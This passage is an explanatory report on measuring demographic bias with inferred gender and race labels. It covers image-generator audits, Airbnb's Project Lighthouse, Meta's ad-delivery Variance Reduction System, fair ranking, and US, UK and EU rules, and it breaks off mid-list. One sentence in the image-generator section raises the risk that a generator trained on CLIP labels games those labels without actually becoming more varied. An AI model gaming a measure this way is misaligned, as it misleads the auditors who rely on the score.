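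Scheuerman and colleagues wanted companies to stop classifying gender and to offer more specific labels, such as "long hair" or "make-up", according to the University of Colorado Boulder's *facial recognition software has gender problem* (2019). Such labels make fewer claims about the person. But an auditor can't use them to compare the treatment of men and women without first deciding which hairstyles count as male or female, which again means inferring gender from appearance.

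### Labeling people who do not exist

An auditor of an image generator may want to know how often the prompt "a photo of a lawyer" produces a picture of a man. The person in the picture has no identity to mislabel, so the main objection to automatic gender recognition doesn't apply, and the auditor can measure only perceived gender and race.

Auditors usually generate many pictures from prompts that don't mention gender or race, label them with software, and compare each group's share. The labels can come from FairFace and similar classifiers, or from CLIP, a model that learned to match pictures with captions. CLIP converts a picture and phrases such as "A photo of a male" and "A photo of a female" into lists of numbers, and the phrase whose list is most similar to the picture's becomes the label. Other studies question a vision-language model. *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for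 Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation* (2026), for instance, used questions about whether the person "appears" White, Black, Asian, Indian or Latino.

Using several labelers is particularly important in that study because it trains a generator to produce more varied people and measures success by CLIP's labels. The generator could learn to score better on those labels without its pictures looking any more varied to people. The study therefore also reports results from FairFace and a vision-language model. This is a sensible precaution, but all three labelers could make the same mistakes, and no human viewers labeled the pictures.

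### How the choice of labeler changes the result

In *Do Existing Testing Tools Really Uncover Gender Bias in Text-to-Image Models?*, Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2025) had two people label the gender shown in all 6,000 pictures they generated. Stable Diffusion XL, Stable Diffusion 3 and Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 each made 20 pictures for each of 100 prompts. The labelers saw a man in about 64% of the pictures and a woman in 24%. They could not tell in the other 12%, usually because the picture showed several people, nobody or no visible face.

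For each prompt, the researchers calculated

|pictures of men − pictures of women| ÷ (pictures of men + pictures of women)

and averaged the result over all prompts. A score of 1 means that every prompt produced only men or only women. The table compares the score based on human labels with the scores from several automatic labelers.

| Labeler | Stable Diffusion XL | Stable Diffusion 3 | Dreamlike |
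|---|---|---|---|
| Human viewers | 0.752 | 0.730 | 0.631 |
| CLIP | 0.686 | 0.701 | 0.600 |
| CLIP with a 90% cut-off | 0.820 | 0.794 | 0.801 |
| FairFace | 0.763 | 0.726 | 0.596 |
| Face++ | 0.768 | no result | 0.594 |

According to the human labels, Dreamlike was clearly the least biased generator. CLIP with a cut-off overstated Dreamlike's bias score by 27% and ranked it as more biased than Stable Diffusion 3. Yet this method labeled gender correctly in 98% of the clear pictures it kept, the highest accuracy of any labeler tested.

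The cut-off caused the problem by discarding 81% of the clear pictures, which left only three or four per prompt. With fewer pictures, the score tends to be higher even if there is no bias. A generator equally likely to draw a man or a woman would score about 0.18 on average with 20 pictures per prompt and about 0.38 with four, because the numbers of men and women would often differ by chance. Researchers who use this score should therefore report how many pictures remain after filtering, and shouldn't treat zero as the score of a fair generator.

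Plain CLIP has the opposite problem because it labels every picture, including those without a face. The labels for pictures without a face are more or less arbitrary and can dilute the bias. FairFace avoids much of this because its detector rejected 72% of the unclear pictures while keeping 98% of the clear ones. But FairFace recognized 99% of the men and only 88% of the women, and Face++ recognized 98% of the men and 77% of the women. The tendency to mistake women for men thus also appears with invented faces.

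Such errors can cancel out in the average. MiVOLO, another gender classifier, came closest of the existing tools to the human scores for the three generators as a whole, but FairFace was more accurate for individual prompts. Accuracy on individual prompts matters more to an auditor who wants to know how a generator depicts nurses.

Lyu and colleagues then combined a face detector, a filter for pictures of several people, and CLIP. The combined method came within about 1% of the human score for all three generators. They designed it after studying the errors on these 6,000 pictures and tested it on the same ones, so it may do somewhat worse on other pictures.

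Their score also assumes that a fair generator would draw equal numbers of men and women for every prompt. An audit could instead compare the images with the real workforce. Lyu and colleagues cite a Bloomberg investigation in which women made up about 3% of Stable Diffusion's pictures of judges, compared with 34% of judges in the United States. Stable Diffusion fails by either standard in this case, but for many jobs the choice of standard would change the result.

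The choice of score can matter as much as the labeler. *BiasIG* (2026) tested eight generators and found that all except Stable Diffusion 1.5 were fairly balanced by sex but much less so by race. The seven included Stable Diffusion XL, the most gender-biased generator in Lyu's test. The two studies used different prompts and scores, so they don't necessarily contradict each other. For example, a generator that draws only male lawyers and only female nurses could produce equal numbers of men and women overall, but Lyu's formula would give it the worst possible score.

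### Race in generated pictures

Recent studies report very different accuracy for race labels on AI-generated images of people. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) prompted two image generators for people of a stated race and gender and counted a label as correct if it matched the prompt. FairFace and CLIP each labeled race correctly more than 95% of the time, and DeepFace did so 88% of the time. *Embedding Arithmetic* (2026) found that CLIP labeled gender perfectly but race poorly.

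The high scores come from an easy test. An image generator asked for an Asian woman will probably draw someone who fits the stereotype, which software should recognize easily. The people it draws when the prompt doesn't mention race may be harder to classify. The test also left out Middle Eastern and Latino people because classifiers often confuse them with other groups. On real photographs that included those groups, FairFace had agreed with observers 82% of the time.

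Other studies solve the same problem by merging groups. The software in *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* (2025) puts White, Middle Eastern and Latino people into one category. This makes the labels more reliable, but a generator that replaced every Latino person with a white one would get the same score. Anyone comparing scores from two audits of image generators should first check which categories each audit used.

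*Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) studies how the people in generated pictures change when the prompt asks for an emotion. It distinguishes between comparing a generator with the outside world and comparing the generator's responses to different prompts, which helps in judging when labeling errors matter. In a cross-check with two other classifiers, FairFace labeled only 70 to 80% of White faces as White, whatever the emotion. It rarely confused White and Asian faces, so it probably put most of the rest in groups such as Latino or Middle Eastern.

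Suppose a generator draws White people in 80% of its happy pictures and 60% of its angry ones, and a classifier recognizes 75% of White faces and never labels anyone else White. The classifier would label 60% of the happy pictures and 45% of the angry ones White. Both figures are far too low, so comparing them with the world's population would be misleading. The difference between the emotions would also be too small, at 15 points instead of 20, but in the right direction. If the classifier recognized White faces less often when they looked angry, even the comparison between emotions could be misleading, so the study tested each emotion separately.

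Classifier errors may not change the basic conclusion, because the racial makeup of the generated pictures differed so much from that of the world's population. Depending on the generator, between 23% and 81% of the people pictured would have had to belong to a different group for the two to match. An error rate of 20 or 30% for one group could explain much of the lowest figure but not the highest.

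### Comparing pictures without labeling each person

In *Stable Bias* (2023), Luccioni and colleagues tried to avoid assigning a gender or race to individual people in generated images. They generated portraits from prompts that named a gender and an ethnic group, and used software to group similar-looking portraits into clusters. They then generated pictures of people in many jobs and matched each picture to the most similar cluster. If most of the pictures for a job match a cluster whose portraits came mainly from prompts for white men, the generator draws people in that job much as it draws white men. An auditor can use these matches to compare jobs or generators without deciding any one person's gender or race.

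This method handles ambiguous faces better than a classifier that must pick a category, and it needs no labels from human viewers. But explaining what a cluster means still requires categories, since the explanation relies on the words in the original prompts. The clusters also reflect the generator's stereotypes of each group, and pictures may look similar because of clothing or lighting. The study also used some automatic labels, according to Lyu and colleagues, who list it among those that used BLIP, a vision-language model, to detect gender in generated pictures. Clusters can show that a generator draws judges and cleaners differently, but an auditor who wants to know what share of the judges are women still needs a label for each picture.

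## Airbnb and Meta: platforms that label their own users

Airbnb and Meta have both assigned race labels to their own users. Airbnb uses the labels to measure how often guests of different races get the booking they want. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, built a system that uses them to change who sees housing ads. A wrong label makes Airbnb's estimate less accurate, while at Meta it can affect who sees an ad.

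### Why Airbnb chose perceived race

Black travelers had complained for years, often under the hashtag #AirbnbWhileBlack, that Airbnb hosts turned them away because of their race. In 2018 Airbnb stopped showing hosts a guest's photograph before the host confirmed the booking, according to Entrepreneur. The company launched Project Lighthouse in the United States in 2020 to find out whether changes like this worked.

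Airbnb's anti-discrimination team explains the method in a technical paper, *Measuring discrepancies in Airbnb guest acceptance rates using anonymized demographic data* (Basu, Berman and colleagues, 2022). An outside company's staff look at each guest's first name and profile photograph and record what race they think the guest is. The team chose to measure perceived race because hosts who discriminate act on their impression of a guest. It insisted on human raters because it thought face software needed more scrutiny from civil rights and privacy groups, and because it had found BISG too inaccurate in early tests to measure the gap in acceptance rates precisely.

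However, the raters see more than the host, who receives the guest's first name with a request but no longer the photograph. If a Black woman is called Emily, the raters will probably label her Black, while the host may assume she is white. The labels therefore measure how people would generally perceive a guest, which isn't always how the host perceived the guest when deciding.

### Keeping the labels apart from the accounts

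Basu and colleagues wanted to make sure that nobody, including Airbnb's own staff, could use the labels to look up guests by race. The process has five steps:

1. An analyst counts how many of each guest's booking requests hosts accepted and rejected.
2. Software gives each guest a random number, makes the counts less exact, and discards the link between the number and the guest's account.
3. The software puts the random numbers, first names and photographs in a file that only the outside company can decrypt. Airbnb can't reopen it.
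4. The raters label each person and send back only the random numbers and the labels.
5. Airbnb matches the labels to the counts, then deletes the random numbers and both files. The remaining data delete themselves after 30 days.

The counts have to be less exact because they can identify people. If only one guest has had 11 requests accepted and one rejected, anyone with access to Airbnb's main database can work out who it is. The team uses a privacy test called p-sensitive k-anonymity. At least k guests must share each combination of counts that appears in the data, and each group of guests with the same counts must include at least p different races. Without the second rule, someone who knew which group a guest was in could learn the guest's race if everyone in the group had the same label.

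The paper illustrates the test with five guests, setting both k and p to 2.

| Guest | Accepted and rejected | Counts after grouping | Raters' label | Stored label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1.5 | White | White |
| B | 1 and 2 | 1 and 1.5 | White | Black |
| C | 2 and 1 | 2 and 1 | White | White |
| D | 2 and 1 | 2 and 1 | Black | Black |
| E | 11 and 1 | removed | none | none |

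The software averages the rejections of A and B so that their counts match, and removes E, whose counts are unlike anyone else's. Since the raters labeled both A and B white, it then picks one at random and changes that person's label.

This protects A and B by storing a label that Airbnb knows may be wrong. With the raters' labels, hosts accepted 50% of the white guests' requests and 67% of the Black guest's. With the stored labels, both rates are 55%, so the gap disappears. This effect is much smaller in a large dataset. In most of the team's simulations with k of at least 5, fewer than 1% of guests were in a group where everyone had the same label.

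The team also simulated experiments with 400,000 booking requests, in which a change to the website narrowed the acceptance gap by 1 percentage point. The average estimate of that effect was 0.97 points when k was 5 and 0.89 when k was 100. The team concluded that it could use a k of 5 and a p of 2, and make up for the lost precision by running longer experiments. But the simulations treated each guest's group as known, so they don't show how much the raters' mistakes would distort the result.

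The test prevents anyone from being certain of a guest's race, but they could still make a good guess. If four of the five people in a group are labeled white, someone who knows that a guest is in that group can be fairly confident that the guest is white. The outside company is another weak point, because its staff handle the names, photographs and labels together. The team rated it likely that someone there could match the photographs to public pictures. The team was researching ways to alter faces to make them harder to identify, but this might also make race harder to judge.

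### The gap in booking success

Airbnb's published figures use the "booking success rate", the share of attempts to reserve a home that end in a confirmed booking. The 2021 figures came from a random sample of 750,000 reservation requests, according to Fortune (2022). The table shows these and the 2023 figures from Airbnb's *2024 Project Lighthouse Update* (2024).

| Guests perceived as | 2021 | 2023 |
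|---|---|---|
| Black | 91.4% | 94.8% |
| Latino or Hispanic | 93.4% | 95.8% |
| Asian | 93.4% | 95.7% |
| White | 94.1% | 96.2% |

The gap in booking success rates between Black and white guests fell from 2.7 percentage points in 2021 to 1.4 in 2023, a drop Airbnb describes as nearly half. The improvement looks smaller when failure rates are compared instead. Black guests' attempts failed 46% more often than white guests' in 2021 and 37% more often in 2023. Much of the narrowing in percentage points came from failures becoming rarer for everyone.

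Neither figure measures only discrimination by hosts. Most of the reservations in the first analysis used Instant Book, which confirms a stay without asking the host, according to The Spokesman-Review. Including them shrinks any gap caused by how hosts treat the other requests. If 60% of the attempts in both groups had been instant and all of those had succeeded, the 2021 gap among the rest would have been almost 7 points. But guests perceived as Black or Latino used Instant Book less, largely because many had no reviews and some hosts require them. Part of the overall gap could therefore exist even if hosts treated all requests alike.

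Airbnb's changes mostly addressed these indirect causes. It relaxed the definition of a good track record, so that more guests qualify for Instant Book, and made it easier for the booker's travel companions to receive reviews. It also made pending requests more prominent, so that fewer go unanswered, and now asks hosts for more specific reasons when they decline. Laura Murphy, the company's civil rights adviser, said that hiding photographs had helped less than expected. In Oregon, Airbnb tested showing hosts only a guest's initials until they confirm the booking.

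Airbnb believes that changes informed by Project Lighthouse supported hundreds of thousands of bookings over two years. This is plausible, but the update only compares 2021 with 2023, and other things may have changed in between. The team had designed its method for randomized experiments, which would provide much better evidence, but the update doesn't report results from any, or how often the raters' labels were wrong.

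### How Meta's system steers an advertisement

Advertisers on Meta choose an audience, but Meta's algorithms decide who in that audience sees the ad. In June 2022 the Justice Department alleged that these algorithms relied partly on users' race and sex, and that Meta had broken the Fair Housing Act. Meta denied wrongdoing but settled. It paid a penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum, and promised to build what became the Variance Reduction System (VRS), according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Meta Platforms*.

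The system compares the people who see a housing ad with those who could have seen it. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, explain the calculation. Meta takes sex from users' profiles and estimates race with BISG, giving people a label if one group has a probability of at least 50%. It then calculates each group's share of the ad's impressions (the number of times the ad appears on someone's screen) and compares it with the group's share of all the ads that the eligible audience saw in the previous 30 days. The "variance" is

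½ × the sum, over all groups, of |share of eligible impressions − share of this ad's impressions|

Suppose men and women each make up half of the eligible impressions, but 40% of the ad's impressions go to men and 60% to women. The variance is ½ × (10% + 10%), or 10%, meaning that a tenth of the ad's impressions would have to move from women to men to match the eligible split.

Meta adds random noise to the counts for each racial group before it calculates the variance. This technique, called differential privacy, is meant to stop anyone from working out an individual's estimated race from the totals. Meta also doesn't keep the estimates in its user database.

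The system then changes the ad's chances in the auctions that decide which ad a user sees. An ad's score in an auction is

advertiser's bid × estimated chance that the user responds + quality score

In an invented example, an ad with a $5 bid, a 2% chance of a click and a quality score of 0.03 has a total of 0.13 and loses to a rival with 0.14. If the system multiplies the bid by 1.2, the total rises to 0.15 and the ad wins. A machine-learning model decides whether to raise or lower each bid, using the latest variance and a numerical summary of the user. The model doesn't receive the user's race or sex, so it can correct a racial imbalance only if the summary contains information related to race. The BISG labels influence its choices only through the group totals.

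### The targets and the reviews

The settlement required only a minimum share of housing ads to have a variance of 10% or less, and set another minimum share for 5% or less. Guidehouse, an outside consulting firm, checked the results every four months. The table gives the percentage of ads within each limit, among those with more than 1,000 impressions. The figures come from Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2023) and its 2024 review of the same name.

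| | Target, early 2023 | Result, January to April 2023 | Target from the end of 2023 | Result, May to August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, within 10% | 82.6 | 89.7 | 91.7 | 95.1 |
| Sex, within 5% | 73.2 | 81.6 | 84.5 | 89.0 |
| Estimated race, within 10% | 72.2 | 77.2 | 81.0 | 85.5 |
| Estimated race, within 5% | 54.3 | 56.7 | 61.0 | 68.8 |

Meta met every target, but a variance of 10% can hide a large disparity for a small group. If Black users account for 10% of eligible impressions and an ad reaches none of them, the variance can be 10%, and the ad counts as a success. Meta also calculates the variance separately for race and sex. If an ad reached only Black men and white women, in equal numbers, both variances could be zero even though no Black woman saw it.

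Guidehouse recalculated the results from totals that Meta supplied and got the same answers, which confirms Meta's arithmetic but not the totals. The firm had no individual-level data and ran no test ads. Meta proposed and paid the firm, with the Justice Department's consent.

It did create artificial users and ads to see how Meta's choices affected the results. Adding noise reduced the share of ads within the 5% limit from 54.2% to an average of 32.9%, so the noise made Meta's results look worse. For one ad, the calculated variance ranged from 2.9% to 26.3% over 30 runs on identical data. The BISG cut-off had an even larger effect. Without noise, raising the probability required for a label from 50% to 60% reduced the share of artificial ads within the 10% limit from 96.0% to 59.5%.

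Guidehouse accepted the 50% cut-off because it is common practice in the financial industry. That is a weak reason when a small change in the cut-off can turn a pass into a failure. The artificial ads can't show what would have happened to the real ads, but the settlement could have required Meta to report its results at several cut-offs.

### A test from outside

Imana and colleagues tested the system by running 36 pairs of identical ads, with the system on for one ad in each pair and off for the other. They chose ads that Meta's algorithms might skew, such as ads for golf and for a hair product aimed at Black women. None of the ads was for housing, but labeling an ad as housing switches the system on. The audiences came from North Carolina's voter file. Meta reports where people see an ad but not their race, so the researchers picked only Black voters in some parts of the state and only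 white voters in others, so that location would indicate race.

In the 18 pairs that tested race, the variance was above 10% for every ad that ran without the system and below 10% for every ad that ran with it. The researchers didn't know the eligible shares, so they instead used the average result of the ads that ran with the system. This favors the system, since any set of similar results will be close to its own average. But the average for Black users, 42%, was close to their estimated 43% share of the accounts that Meta had matched to the voter list, so the finding is probably sound.

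The test results are also encouraging for BISG. Meta steered the ads using inferred race, while the researchers measured the outcome using the race recorded in the voter file. The inferred labels were evidently accurate enough to move the ads toward the right groups, at least between Black and white voters in one state.

On average, ads with the system reached 9.8% fewer people and cost 12% more per thousand people reached. In four of the six tests of the hair-product ad, both groups saw it less than they had without the system, which researchers call "leveling down". The settlement allows this because the variance falls whether the underserved group sees more ads or the other group sees fewer. The researchers also tried splitting the advertiser's budget, which reached more people in every group at a lower cost, so balance was possible without these losses.

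The targets had other loopholes. They counted impressions rather than people, so an ad shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as perfectly balanced. They also counted every ad equally, whatever its size. Using a sample of political ads, the researchers calculated that if Meta left out the largest 19% of ads, as the 10% race target would permit, the requirement would not cover 79% of all impressions. They had no evidence that Meta did this. *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025) recommends measuring how many people an ad reaches, forbidding leveling down and giving outside auditors the data they need.

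### After the settlement

The settlement and the court's oversight of it ran to June 27, 2026, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*. It isn't publicly clear whether Meta still uses the system or what results the system now gets. The department's case page, last updated in January 2025, lists five reviews, the last of which Guidehouse revised in December 2024.

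Meta voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads, for which the settlement set no targets. Imana and colleagues ran the hair-product ad under each label. Black users received 60 to 65% of the impressions without the system and 43 to 44% when the ad was labeled as housing. With a job or credit label, they received 55 to 60%, so the system corrected much less of the imbalance. The test used a single ad shown to three audiences, but the results suggest that the binding targets made a difference. The Fair Housing Act still applies to Meta's housing ads, but it doesn't set numerical targets.

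### Measuring a gap and acting on it

Airbnb discards the link to a guest's account before the race label arrives, so it can't use the label, whether right or wrong, to treat that guest differently. It can only use the labels to find gaps between racial groups and change the website for everyone. Errors in the labels may still lead Airbnb to respond too weakly or fix the wrong thing.

Meta's labels feed back into the auctions, so mistakes affect individual users. If the system raises bids for users who resemble those labeled Black, it may pass over Black users whom BISG misses, such as those in mostly white neighborhoods. This wouldn't show up in the compliance figures, which rely on the same labels. Greenwald and colleagues described a similar problem in lending: a lender could close the gap that a regulator measures with BISG while part of the real gap remains. An institution that acts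 on inferred labels therefore needs a second source of data, such as a sample of people who have reported their race, to check the outcome.

### When a fair ranking makes things worse

Acting on inferred labels can even harm the group it is meant to help. *When Fair Ranking Meets Uncertain Inference* (Ghosh, Dutt and Wilson, 2021) tested this with an algorithm that LinkedIn developed for ranking job candidates. The algorithm reorders a list so that each group's share of the top places roughly matches its share of the whole list. If 30% of the candidates are women, the top ten must include at least three.

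They first simulated lists of people from three or four racial groups and varied how often the algorithm received the right label. The rankings became less fair as more labels were wrong, and some were less fair than the original list. But the simulations included labels that were right only 10% of the time, which is worse than guessing, so the real lists are more informative.

The study used ranked lists of 3,251 chess players, 3,308 startup founders and 1,115 equestrians. The people listed had stated their gender, and three online workers judged each person's race from a photograph. The researchers compared rankings based on this information with rankings based on labels that software inferred from names or faces.

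In the chess list, all the rankings based on inferred labels were much less fair than the one based on the reference labels, and one was less fair than the original list. The labels for that ranking came from a name tool that had labeled 15 white men and two Asian men as Hispanic. The algorithm counted them toward the Hispanic men's share of the top places, and the actual Hispanic men ended up with less representation than in the original list.

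The equestrian list improved overall and kept most of the benefit despite the labeling errors. But Hispanic men were now at a disadvantage, which they hadn't been in the original list. Some white women whom the tools had labeled Asian men rose sharply, while most of the tools failed to correct the low representation of actual Asian men. Some groups were so small that one or two labels could change their results; the list included only seven Asian men. The same could happen to a small minority in a real pool of job applicants.

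Ghosh and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't give inferred labels to a fair-ranking algorithm unless the labels are extremely accurate. One alternative is to use probabilities instead of fixed labels, as in Mehrotra and Vishnoi's method, which *Predictive Uncertainty-based Bias Mitigation in Ranking* (2023) describes. *When Fair Ranking Meets Uncertain Inference* anticipates this idea and objects that such rankings are fair only on average, so any single list may still be unfair. This is a serious problem for an employer who draws up one shortlist, but less so for an ad that goes through thousands of auctions, where many of the errors can average out.

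### The case for acting on imperfect labels

The best argument for Meta's approach is that a rule against acting on inferred race would have left its ad delivery skewed. In the outside test, Meta's ordinary algorithms produced a skew of more than 10% in all 18 race comparisons, and the company had no self-reported race data to correct them. The inferred labels were often wrong about individuals, but using them brought ad delivery much closer to the racial balance of the audience.

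Ghosh and colleagues would rather have platforms ask people for their demographic information. Those who answer would be labeled more accurately, but the platform would hold a record of their race that it could misuse, and many users might refuse. If people don't want to share the information, the researchers suggest asking whether an algorithm should rank them at all. That question is reasonable for job applicants but less helpful for a social network that has to choose which ad to show.

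The argument is strongest where a wrong label does a person little harm and the system makes many small decisions. Someone who misses one apartment ad because of a wrong label will probably see others, but a job applicant who drops off a shortlist may miss out on the job. Even for ads, the argument depends on evidence that using the labels improves on the uncorrected system for each group, and a low average variance is not evidence of that.

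## Rules on inferred data in Colorado, New York City, the UK and the EU

Lawmakers and regulators disagree about whether an audit may use inferred labels. Meta estimated its users' race with BISG under a settlement with the US government, and Colorado drafted a rule that would require life insurers to infer race. New York City bars employers from using inferred labels in audits of hiring tools, and Britain's data protection regulator considers such labels too inaccurate to be lawful for that purpose. EU law restricts inferring ethnicity, especially from faces, but makes a narrow exception for finding bias.

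### Colorado: insurers would have to infer race

In 2021 the Colorado General Assembly enacted SB21-169, *Concerning Protecting Consumers from Unfair Discrimination in Insurance Practices*. The law bars insurers from using outside data about customers, such as credit scores, shopping habits and court records, or algorithms that use such data, in a way that unfairly discriminates by race, sex or several other traits. Insurers must test for this discrimination as far as is practicable, but the law doesn't require them to ask customers their race.

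The state's insurance regulator proposed to fill that gap with BIFSG. The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Draft Proposed New Regulation 10-2-xx*, released for informal comment in September 2023, sets out a test for life insurers:

1. The insurer uses BIFSG to estimate whether each applicant is Hispanic, Black, Asian or Pacific Islander, or white.
2. A regression compares each group's approval rate with that of white applicants. The insurer may adjust for age, gender, tobacco use, the type of policy and the amount of cover.
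3. If a difference is statistically significant (p below 0.05) and amounts to at least 5 percentage points, the insurer must investigate further. Otherwise this part of the test ends.
4. A second regression does the same for the price per $1,000 of cover. Here the threshold is a price at least 5% above the average for all policies.
5. To find the cause, the insurer fits a model of its decisions twice, once without the race estimates and once with them. If the coefficient of any outside data source changes, the insurer must treat that source as unfairly discriminatory and fix the problem.

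The regressions use a yes-or-no variable for each group, but the draft doesn't specify how to convert BIFSG's probabilities into a yes or a no. The choice of method could determine whether an insurer passes. With the error rates that Xin and colleagues found among Black and white voters, the measured gap would be about a third smaller than the true gap if mislabeled people had the same outcomes as the rest of their group. A true gap of 7 points would then be measured as 4.6, and the insurer could stop testing. If labeling errors are correlated with neighborhood wealth, the test could instead flag a gap that is really below 5 points.

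The last step is sensible in principle, because if a credit score predicts refusals partly by standing in for race, adding race to the model should take over some of the score's effect. But the draft sets no minimum change, and adding a variable to a regression nearly always moves the other coefficients a little, so almost any data source could fail. BIFSG also relies on addresses, so a source that mainly reflects where people live could fail even if it had no connection with race among people in the same neighborhood.

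The draft's last step is stricter than SB21-169 because it doesn't account for the insurer's losses or costs. Under the law, a worse outcome for one group is unfair only if it exceeds what those losses and costs would reasonably explain.

Colorado still hasn't adopted a testing rule. The life insurers' trade association presented its own version in June 2024, according to Willkie's *Colorado Division of Insurance Adopts Amended AI Governance Regulation* (2025). A separate state rule on how insurers must govern their algorithms now also covers car and health insurers, according to InsureReinsure's *Colorado Division of Insurance Expands AI Governance and Framework Regulation* (2025). That rule requires insurers to describe their testing in annual reports, but the regulator has waived this requirement.

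In its *Revised Bulletin No. B-10.004* (2025), the Colorado Division of Insurance applied the waiver only to life insurers' 2024 and 2025 reports and expected later reports to include the tests. In June 2026 the regulator removed that deadline. The waiver now covers life, car and health insurers until the state adopts a testing rule, according to ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*.

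New York State has taken a looser approach. In Insurance Circular Letter No. 7 (2024), its Department of Financial Services tells insurers to check whether outside data and AI systems disadvantage protected groups. The check covers groups whose members an insurer can identify from its own data or reasonably infer with accepted statistical methods. The department suggests several ways to measure a disparity but sets no threshold like Colorado's. The letter is guidance, while Colorado's draft would become a binding regulation if adopted.

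### New York City: no inferred labels in hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144 prohibits employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. The DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, gives the main calculation:

impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most-selected group

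If a tool advances 50% of men and 40% of women, the women's impact ratio is 0.8. For tools that score applicants, the share of a group scoring above the median replaces the selection rate. The auditor calculates the ratios by sex, race and both together, and may leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data. The employer must publish the results but doesn't have to stop using a tool with low ratios, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

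The audit must use "historical data", meaning data collected while employers used the tool. That definition does not mention inference, but the city's guidance, DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), bans it: "Imputed or inferred data cannot be used to conduct a bias audit." The guidance gives the definition of historical data as its reason and makes no argument about accuracy or privacy. This is a rather thin basis, because employers do collect the names from which an auditor would infer race. Still, the ban usefully stops employers from trying several name tools and cut-offs and publishing the most flattering result.

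Employers can't estimate applicants' race from their names. The calculations leave out applicants who decline to state their race or sex, and the employer reports how many there were. If the auditor decides that too few applicants remain, the audit may use data from other employers or "test data", which can describe invented applicants. The city has set no standards for test data.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, examined the 116 audits they could find from the law's first 16 months. In 83% of them, race or sex was missing for some applicants, and in several, far more applicants had missing information than known. About one in six of the published reports used test data. One of these audits gave made-up applicants scores from a random-number generator, so its results don't show how the tool treats applicants.

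To show how much the missing people could matter, Gerchick and colleagues assumed that all of them belonged to one group. If x people are missing, the lowest possible selection rate for the group is

number known to be selected ÷ (number known to have applied + x)

and the highest is

(number known to be selected + x) ÷ (number known to have applied + x)

Dividing a group's lowest and highest possible selection rates by the selection rate of the most-selected group gives a range for its impact ratio. This range can be wide. The sample audit in New York City's rule reports an impact ratio of 0.84 for Black applicants, based on 170 selected out of 390, and leaves out 250 people whose race or sex is unknown. If all 250 were Black, the ratio could be anywhere from 0.51 to 1.27, depending on how many of them were selected.

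In the real audits, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8, the usual warning level in American employment law. That is an extreme case, since the missing applicants are unlikely to belong to a single group. The figure fell to 28% when Gerchick and colleagues assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" its standards even in audits where race or sex was unknown for the vast majority of applicants.

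The law was still in effect in August 2026, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), but the city has barely enforced it. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that in December 2025 state auditors called enforcement "ineffective" and criticized the handling of complaints and the accuracy of compliance checks. The city has promised to adopt most of the auditors' recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Better enforcement would probably produce more bias audits, but it wouldn't make more applicants state their race.

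### The UK: a regulator's three objections

Between August 2023 and May 2024, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces British data protection law, carried out voluntary audits of companies that make AI recruitment tools. Several companies inferred applicants' gender and ethnicity, often from their names, to check the tools for bias. Some tools also used inferred traits to help recruiters find candidates who would make their workforce more diverse. The ICO's *AI tools in recruitment* (2024) gives three main objections to using inferred labels to monitor bias.

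The first is accuracy. The companies could estimate ethnicity only in broad categories such as white, Black and Asian, and gender only as male or female. They could not infer most of the other traits that British equality law protects. They also generally couldn't show that their labels were reliable enough to detect bias, so a biased tool might pass the test.

The ICO also says that inferred ethnicity is "special category data", the legal term for sensitive information that needs extra justification, and objects that some companies had not treated it that way and had no lawful basis for processing it. The ICO discusses gender and ethnicity together, but the statutory list of special categories includes racial or ethnic origin, not gender. A gender label therefore doesn't need the extra justification, though it is still personal data and must be fair and accurate.

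Finally, applicants didn't always know that a company had inferred an ethnicity for them, and they couldn't see the label, so they had little chance to correct it.

The ICO concluded that inferred data "will not be adequate and accurate enough" for monitoring bias and will therefore break the law. This goes further than its findings, because the companies' failure to prove their labels accurate doesn't show that nobody could. A weighted estimate of a group average can also be useful even when many individual labels would be wrong. But this is the regulator's reading of the law, and an employer that ignores it takes a considerable legal risk.

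The ICO (2024) said in a statement about the audits that it had told the companies to collect accurate information directly from candidates. One company already did this with an optional survey after its game-based assessment, and attached the answers to an anonymous profile. It put data from people who skipped the survey into a separate dataset, which it used for a further check of the tool.

The ICO also considered the diversity forms that new employees fill in. These are more accurate than guesses from names, but using them to test a hiring tool would probably break the rule against reusing data for an incompatible purpose. They also leave out rejected applicants, so an employer can't calculate a selection rate from them.

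The ICO still demands testing. In March 2026 it published draft guidance and a report, *Recruitment rewired*, based on evidence from more than 30 employers, according to DLA Piper's *UK ICO report on automated decision making in recruitment* (2026). The report urges employers to do more to monitor bias. Dechert's *UK data regulator calls for review of automated recruitment* explains that a 2025 law made it easier to let software make decisions without human involvement, except where the decision involves special category data. An employer that used inferred ethnicity in the hiring tool itself could lose that freedom.

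### The EU: separate rules for names and faces

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), on which British law is still closely based, also restricts data "revealing racial or ethnic origin". The EU's Court of Justice interprets such wording broadly. In 2022 it ruled that publishing the name of an official's partner could reveal the official's sexual orientation, and that information deduced this way gets the same protection as information stated openly. In a 2023 case about Meta, it added that the protection applies whether or not the information is correct, so a company can't avoid the rule by showing that its ethnicity labels are often wrong.

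Inferring race from a face can also break the AI Act. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned systems that use biometric data, such as facial features, to categorize individual people by any of these traits:

- race
- political opinions
- trade union membership
- religious or philosophical beliefs
- sex life or sexual orientation

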